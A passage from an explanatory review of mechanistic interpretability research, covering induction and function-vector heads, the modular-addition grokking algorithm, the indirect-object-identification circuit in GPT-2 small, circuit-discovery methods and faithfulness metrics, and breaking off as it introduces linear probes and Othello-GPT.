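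Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in seven of the 12 models none did. But a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, so removing the strongest induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. That could explain earlier results in favour of induction heads, such as Crosbie and Shutova's, which *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites in support of the 2022 claim. Yin and Steinhardt also saw few-shot accuracy fall when they removed induction heads without allowing for the overlap.

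Sparing the top function-vector heads changed the result. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on the 2022 measure, the gap in loss between early and late tokens, in models above 345 million parameters. In the smallest model, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so extrapolating from small models would have given the wrong answer.

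Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt followed the training of seven models, in which induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They speculated that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex one, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

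Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to that test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with a billion parameters, one as usual and one with a loss that left out tokens an induction head could have predicted by copying, which were 31.7% of the training tokens. The second model ended up 66% less accurate than the first at repeating random sequences, and its training showed no sudden change. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

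Both models were then tested on 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the one discouraged from copying. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, the figures were 15.1% and 22.1%, but this comparison favours the model that copies less, because copying an answer from the prompt is then always wrong. More importantly, both models acquired the ability to do these tasks at about the same point in training, and function-vector heads still formed in the model discouraged from copying.

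This counts against the idea that models need induction heads to appear suddenly before they can learn from examples. It does not show that models can learn from examples without induction heads, because the second model still had some, though fewer and weaker. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind, although a larger pair of models gave similar results.

Newer work mostly supports this division of labour. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with models that gained layers during training or ran the same layers repeatedly. In all three types, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. In the two modified types, induction heads mattered more for predicting later tokens once the researchers had removed enough heads.

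Induction heads matter most in tasks that depend on token order. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that removing them impaired a model's ability to recall a list in order more than removing random heads did. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. The performance of a model with 3 billion parameters also dropped sharply but stayed above chance.

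Even copying involves more than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small open models and measured how well they could still continue a repeated sequence. Removing the head clearly reduced this ability in some models but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family, and removing the MLP block in the same layer reduced it as much or more. The comparison is uneven because a block is much larger than a head, but it shows that the original analysis missed something by leaving out MLP blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models with MLP blocks.

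The loose matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed has gained some theoretical support. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can combine evidence from longer and shorter matches, as older statistical language models did. The circuit counts only exact matches when its attention weights are very large, but includes partial matches when they are smaller. The proof does not establish how much of a large model's behaviour such a circuit explains.

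The 2022 study is also good evidence for universality, at least for this circuit. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every ordinary model they examined with more than one layer, and the heads are also part of a larger circuit in GPT-2 small. But they saw signs that GPT-2 can produce the same behaviour in another way. In this version, an early head finds the previous A and copies its position rather than a neighbouring token, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one to reach B. Both versions pass the test on random tokens, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it uses.

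## Modular addition: an algorithm recovered almost completely

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock, because 11 + 3 = 14 and the numbers start again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 14 mod 12 = 2, where "mod 12" means the remainder after division by 12. Circuits researchers got their clearest result from a small transformer trained on such sums. They had earlier read induction heads from the weights of attention-only models. This network also has an MLP block, but they could still write most of its computation as formulas.

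### A network that generalised late

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. The network takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and scores each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest.

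The network memorised the training sums within about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, but did badly on sums it had not seen. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Alethea Power and co-authors had reported this pattern of late, sudden generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking. Accuracy alone could not show whether a general method had formed suddenly or had been developing all along.

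### Adding angles

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It does this at several frequencies. A frequency k sets the angle between one number and the next, w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus. For each frequency, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP blocks combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

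   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

In the last step, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate answer c, so the weights can store them. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. With a prime modulus such as 113, that happens only when c is the correct remainder. The network never has to subtract 113, because doing so would change the angle by a whole number of turns and leave the cosine the same.

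Take P = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, for which the answer is 8 mod 7 = 1. With k = 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further round than the last, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. The identities give a cosine of 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and a sine of −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. Those are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate c | k = 1 only | k = 1 and 2 added | k = 1, 2 and 3 added |
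|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores highest, but 0 and 2 score almost as high. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because every wave peaks at the correct answer while the waves partly cancel elsewhere. Softmax would give the correct answer a probability of 31% with one frequency and 85% with three.

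The problem is worse with 113 candidates. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel when added. But an answer that is wrong by 16 still scores 1.96 out of 2, and the network needs a third frequency to separate it from the correct answer.

### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues looked for these waves with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Numbers modulo 113 allow 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding contained significant amounts of only six, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

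The same five frequencies appeared in the weights from the neurons to the answers. The team measured the neurons' activations along the directions these weights use, and found that cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

The team then altered the network. A network that guessed at random among 113 answers would have a loss of 4.7.

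| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) that the output weights read | 5.27 |

The improvement in the third row is tiny in absolute terms, because the original network already gave every correct answer a probability close to 1. But it shows that the network needed only the five frequencies. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies varied between networks.

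### What happened during training

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far it had developed in earlier snapshots of the network. To calculate "restricted loss", they kept only the key frequencies in the scores, which shows how well the general method works by itself. To calculate "excluded loss", they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training sums, which shows how much it still relies on memorisation.

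Both excluded loss and training loss fell during the first 1,400 epochs, as the network memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the network was replacing memorised answers with the general method. Test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the remaining memorised answers.

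Nanda and colleagues attribute the shift to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than applying one general rule, so weight decay favours the rule. Their other experiments fit this explanation. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never generalised. With 60% or more of the sums to train on, it generalised at once, and with 20% or less it did not generalise within 40,000 epochs.

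These measures are of limited use for warning of sudden changes in other models, because researchers must already know which algorithm the network will learn, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### The multiplication inside the MLP

*Progress measures* claims to "fully" reverse engineer the algorithm, which is slightly too strong. The identities require the network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), which a ReLU neuron cannot do directly. An attention head can multiply, because it scales what it copies by its attention weights. But only two of the four heads did this, for frequencies 35 and 52, so the neurons must produce the products for the other three frequencies.

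The 2023 analysis showed that the products were present in the neurons' activations, but not how the neurons computed them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) therefore says the analysis left the MLP a black box, and proposes that the MLP performs numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up many small pieces. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) checked the original account against a set of axioms. The account satisfied them, but simplified versions that allowed only discrete intermediate values did not fully capture the network's behaviour.

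### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a slightly different network can solve the same problem another way. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and called the algorithm above the Clock. When they held the attention weights constant so that the heads could no longer multiply, the network learned a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

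The Pizza also starts with points on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between a and b. The direction of the midpoint, doubled, gives the angle of a + b. The midpoint is close to the centre when a and b are on nearly opposite sides, and this weakens the score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the example with P = 7 and k = 1, the pairs 4 and 4, 3 and 5, and 2 and 6 all add up to 1 modulo 7. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for each pair, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively.

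When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right and failed on pairs at particular distances from each other. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because each circle works well for some pairs on which another does poorly.

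Which algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much it could use attention, with a sharp boundary between the two algorithms. Many networks fitted neither description. By the paper's strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

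### From addition to shuffling

The 2020 claim of universality, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, is easier to test when researchers know every feature a network could use. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested it using groups in *A Toy Model of Universality*. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few conditions. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. The network is trained on part of the table of combinations and has to fill in the rest. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses this task, training networks on 40% of the table for five objects.

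Mathematicians can represent each element of a group as a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The simplest interesting representation of a shuffle is a single number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd shuffles make an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. This number is the same for all 60 even shuffles, so a network also needs larger matrices to tell them apart.

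Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each candidate c by how close the product is to the matrix for c. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case. In the network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores.

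They described their evidence on universality as mixed. Networks trained on seven groups all appeared to use this general method. But across 50 training runs on the same shuffling task, which differed only in their random starting weights, the networks learned different sets and numbers of representations. A researcher who had analysed one run could therefore expect the same kind of circuit in another, but couldn't predict which representations it would use.

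In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) also disputed the general method. They studied networks trained to combine shuffles of five and six objects, and concluded that the networks sort shuffles into subsets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put the same object first. Both teams had tested their accounts and found them faithful. This disagreement is a more serious problem for the circuits programme than the variation between runs, because it means an explanation can pass such tests while experts still dispute what the network computes.

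### A common description

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the rival accounts describe one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each neuron in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are close together on its own circle, and combining several frequencies leaves only one candidate.

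The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random for a modulus of n, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of n = 113, and ten are enough for a modulus a thousand times larger. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, the networks stayed accurate in most settings.

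The common description covers both the Clock and the Pizza only because it leaves out how each one computes its waves, so one could not learn from it that the Pizza is weak on opposite pairs. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) has a similar limitation. It suggests that both algorithms compute the same map, from a pair of angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. But once the numbers are on a circle, that map is modular addition itself, whereas circuits researchers set out to find the intermediate steps.

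Other papers study why training produces these waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the neuron's random starting weights determine which one wins. This would explain why different runs end up with different frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not produce waves just because a network can use them, and traces their appearance to statistics of the training data.

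### Explanations that shorten a proof

You can prove how accurate one of these networks is without understanding it, by running it on every input. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof. For example, if a neuron responds identically to every shuffle in a coset, checking one shuffle is enough for all of them.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on one-layer, attention-only transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, and a better explanation brings that minimum closer to the model's true accuracy. The main obstacle was that each approximation left small errors with no pattern, and these errors added up. The curve-detector team faced a similar difficulty with the many small weights it could not interpret.

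*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to the dispute about shuffles. In one example, a proof based on the paper's own explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on cosets guaranteed 0%. The coset account may still be true, but it left out too much to guarantee anything about this network. The paper's own proofs gave useful guarantees for a majority of the networks, but not all.

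Newer proofs still cover only small models or narrow claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a readable program, but only on inputs specified in advance. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a mechanism persists when an input changes slightly, and demonstrates this on artificial transformers with up to four layers.

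### A task with a known answer

The modular addition network shows that ordinary training can produce an algorithm people can understand, even though nobody programmed sines and cosines into it. It is weaker evidence that researchers could recover the algorithms in a language model. The network had only one task, and researchers could test their account of it on all 12,769 inputs. They could also recognise the waves, because Fourier analysis is the standard mathematics for repeating quantities. They have no comparable theory to guide them in studying how a model answers questions about history. Language models may do even arithmetic differently from this network, a question Anthropic later investigated in Claude.

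Researchers also needed years of further work on this one task. McCracken and colleagues still could not explain why adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer makes a simple network use a few frequencies instead of all of them.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied formal proof to real language models, mainly GPT-2. It tested replacement networks, which researchers substitute for parts of a model because they are easier to interpret, and found a substantial gap between the replacement and the original in every layer. Training the replacements with verification in mind reduced the gap by 90%.

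## How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The modular addition network had only one task, so researchers could explain nearly everything it did. GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues any kind of text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose one narrow behaviour of this model and looked for the heads responsible. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so the team called the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule that solves it is to find the names, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

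The team measured performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit difference of d makes the first name e^d times as likely as the second, so the average of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as likely as the other. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because other words, such as "the", can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference ignores those words, so explaining it shows how the model chooses between the two names but not why it predicts a name at all.

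Elhage and colleagues could work out how induction heads operate from the weights because their models had no MLP blocks and the input to a first-layer head is only the embedded tokens. In GPT-2 small, the input to a tenth-layer head also includes the outputs of heads and neurons in the nine earlier layers. Wang and colleagues therefore relied mainly on experiments in which they changed activations while the model ran and recorded the effect on the logit difference.

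### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Researchers had already experimented on language models in this way. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied which neurons and heads carry gender bias. They ran a model on a sentence about an occupation, gave one component the activation it would have had if the sentence had stated the person's gender, and measured how much the bias changed. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used both probes and interventions on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They studied how negation can reverse an inference. For example, "she is waltzing" implies "she is dancing", but "she isn't dancing" implies "she isn't waltzing". They concluded that the model had at least partially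 learned an algorithm for handling these reversals.

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero. But later components may depend on the head's usual output, so the model can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with names. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over corrupted prompts, which keep the sentence but use three unrelated names:

"When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to"

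No name appears twice here, so the prompt has no single correct answer. The average keeps what these prompts share with the original, such as the grammar, but removes the information about which name is repeated.

Activation patching takes the replacement from a single corrupted prompt:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but replace one head's output with the saved one.
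3. Let all later components recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of a normal run.

If the logit difference drops sharply, the head matters. But activation patching doesn't show whether the head affects the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It tests the direct connection from one head to a receiver, which may be the final residual stream or the query, key or value of a later head:

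1. Run the model on both prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head's output from the corrupted prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLP blocks recompute.
3. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, replace only the receiver's value with the saved one, and let everything after it recompute.

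Because the other heads stay fixed in step 2, the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLP blocks.

### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

The team worked backwards from the output, found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
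| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and record the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", read this record and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
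| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching to the final stream. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. The team suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this from the weights by passing the stream at each name through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers do the reverse, making the name they attend to less likely. The team speculated that this makes the model less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

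Path patching to the name movers' queries then identified the S-inhibition heads. These heads could be marking a name to avoid ("John") or a position to avoid ("the second name"). The team wrote prompts that reversed one signal or both, and patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those prompts:

| Signals from the S-inhibition heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both original | 3.55 |
| Name reversed | 1.77 |
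| Position reversed | −0.99 |
| Both reversed | −3.16 |

The position signal matters more than the name signal, since reversing it alone makes the model prefer "John". The logit difference is roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed, and t is defined the same way for the name signal.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. An induction head that attends to "went" would normally raise the probability of "went" as the next word, but in this circuit later heads use its output to locate the first "John". Researchers therefore can't assume that a head does the same thing on different kinds of text.

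### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check for others they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had barely affected the output before now supplied the correct name, and one negative name mover began to support it. The team called the eight strongest replacements backup name movers, though it described the cut-off as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in a normal run.

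The team guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a study by McGrath and co-authors that found similar backup behaviour in large language models. Backup behaviour makes a weak ablation result ambiguous, because the component may do nothing or another may have replaced it.

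### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. The first was faithfulness, or how closely the circuit matches the full model. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original 3.56. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it would be the better explanation if faithfulness were the only test.

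A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after the same damage to both. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. For example, if K is the three name movers, the full model still has its backup heads, while the simple circuit has no replacement. The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets, it found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so they gave little hint of what was missing.

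A circuit is minimal if every head in it contributes something, at least when certain other heads have been removed. For example, with one previous-token head already removed, removing the other lowered the logit difference from 2.28 to 1.31. Every head passed this test, but removing the weakest changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The team also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. The team added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John hands over the object. On these prompts the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The team concedes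 that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

The largest gap in the account is the MLP blocks, which kept running in all these tests. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them reduced the logit difference to −1.1.

### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that several teams had followed the same steps. The teams chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, divided the model into connected components, and patched until only the important connections remained. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output, replacing the activation on each connection with its value from a corrupted prompt and computing the KL divergence, which measures how far the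 predicted probabilities have moved from the full model's. If a replacement raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at this level of detail. For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a later year, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But its success depended on the corrupted prompts and the measure used, and it failed at some settings. It can also miss one of two parallel circuits that do the same job, because deleting the first doesn't change the output while the second remains. Researchers must still work out what the remaining components do.

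AI agents may eventually do that part too, but the IOI circuit is now a poor test of them because they may repeat the published account instead of working it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main classes of attention head from that account. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic, though most of its authors worked at Redwood Research.

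ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all connections from two forward runs and one backward run, which computes the gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the formula

effect ≈ (e_corrupted − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

where e is the activation on a connection and L is the measure of performance, with the gradient taken at the original activation. This is essentially gradient × input, the saliency method, applied to a connection inside the model instead of a pixel.

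Attribution patching also shares that method's weakness in flat regions. If the gradient at the original activation is 0, its estimate of the effect is 0, even when real patching would change L. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that Hanna and co-authors later added integrated gradients to attribution patching.

In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real patching. Yet on two of three tasks, attribution patching came closer than ACDC to matching the circuits people had found. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because people may have missed parts of those circuits.

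### What a faithfulness score depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit and found that the 87% depended on how the original team had measured it. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the correct name a larger lead over the other name than the full model did. Taking replacement activations from single corrupted prompts, instead of averaging over many, lowered the score.

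The circuit's score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. In an invented example with two prompts, the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. Both pairs average 2.05, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 90% and 500%, which average 295%. Miller and colleagues found real prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The original figure is therefore accurate on average, but it doesn't show the large errors on individual sentences.

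Some of these choices also change what the circuit has to explain. Zero ablation removes everything a head contributes, so the circuit must include whatever makes the model expect a name. Mean ablation leaves that expectation in place, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can define the best circuit for a task without also specifying the ablation. The choice of ablation can also reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for this research.

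Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores pick the better of two circuits of equal size. They made variants of the IOI circuit by swapping some of its connections, and counted a variant as better if it reproduced more of the model's own answers on new prompts. A faithfulness score based on KL divergence preferred the worse variant in 6.1% of pairs when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other prompts, and in 24.7% when they were replaced with their mean. Among circuits found by ACDC and three other methods, on four tasks, the score using activations from other prompts preferred the worse circuit in 13% to 24% of pairs. Geng and colleagues also used ablation to decide which circuit was better, so these figures measure how often two reasonable scores disagree, not how often either identifies the true mechanism.

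### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Researchers can also patch a single direction within a component's activations, to find exactly where it stores a piece of information. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output as expected even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

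The network outputs its input x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is 0 for every input. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, using its value from a run on x = 3. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch changes the output by using the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, so the result misleadingly suggests that this direction is where the network stores x.

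Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the ninth layer's MLP block to carry the position signal, although the original study had found no significant role for that block. Patching the direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole block slightly increased it. Once they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the patch removed only 13.5%.

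A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it made the model choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time, or 63.1% of the time after the equivalent correction. A patched direction can therefore be one the model actually uses, but a successful patch alone doesn't prove that it is.

### How the methods rank

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare circuit-finding methods on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They define faithfulness as

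f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. They compute f for circuits of many sizes, so that no method benefits from a lucky threshold. One score, circuit-model distance, is the average distance between f and 1, so lower is better.

They also trained a small model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance. The last column below shows how reliably each method ranked the connections in that circuit above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

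| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small on IOI | Distance, Qwen-2.5 on IOI | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants in a competition on the same benchmark improved some scores by combining several methods or by discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples. The best combined method scored 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the benchmark's other measure, the average of f, while integrated gradients scored 1.85. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1.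 A score above 1 means that the circuits favour the correct name more strongly than the model does, which could happen if they leave out components like the negative name movers.

The weak results for real patching are surprising, since attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for real patching because it is slow. They also note that it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Real patching produced the most faithful circuits in the table for GPT-2 small, but it did worse than chance at recovering the one circuit the researchers knew to be correct.

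## Othello-GPT: what a probe can and cannot show

The search for the name-picking circuit began with a behaviour of GPT-2 small, whereas researchers who use probes begin with a property they choose, such as whether a word is a noun, and look for it in a network's activations. A well-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that continues games of Othello. The first researchers to probe it labelled the board in a way that did not match how the model represents it.

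### How a probe works

To train a linear probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations x at one layer, and label each example with the correct value of the property. They then train a table of weights W, with one row for each possible value, so that

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

gives the correct value a high probability. The network's own weights stay fixed. Each row of W is a direction in the layer's activations, which is also how circuits researchers usually describe a feature. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own:

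p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

A probe's accuracy on new examples measures how easily that kind of classifier can extract the property. It does not show that the network added information, because activations cannot contain more information about a property than the input did, as Garg notes in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). The moves of an Othello game determine the position exactly, so a large enough probe could learn to work out the board from the list of moves alone.

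### Has the probe learned the task itself?

From about 2016, researchers in language processing trained probes to predict parts of speech, sentence structure and other linguistic properties. The probes were often very accurate, either because the network had learned some grammar or because the probes had learned it during their own training.

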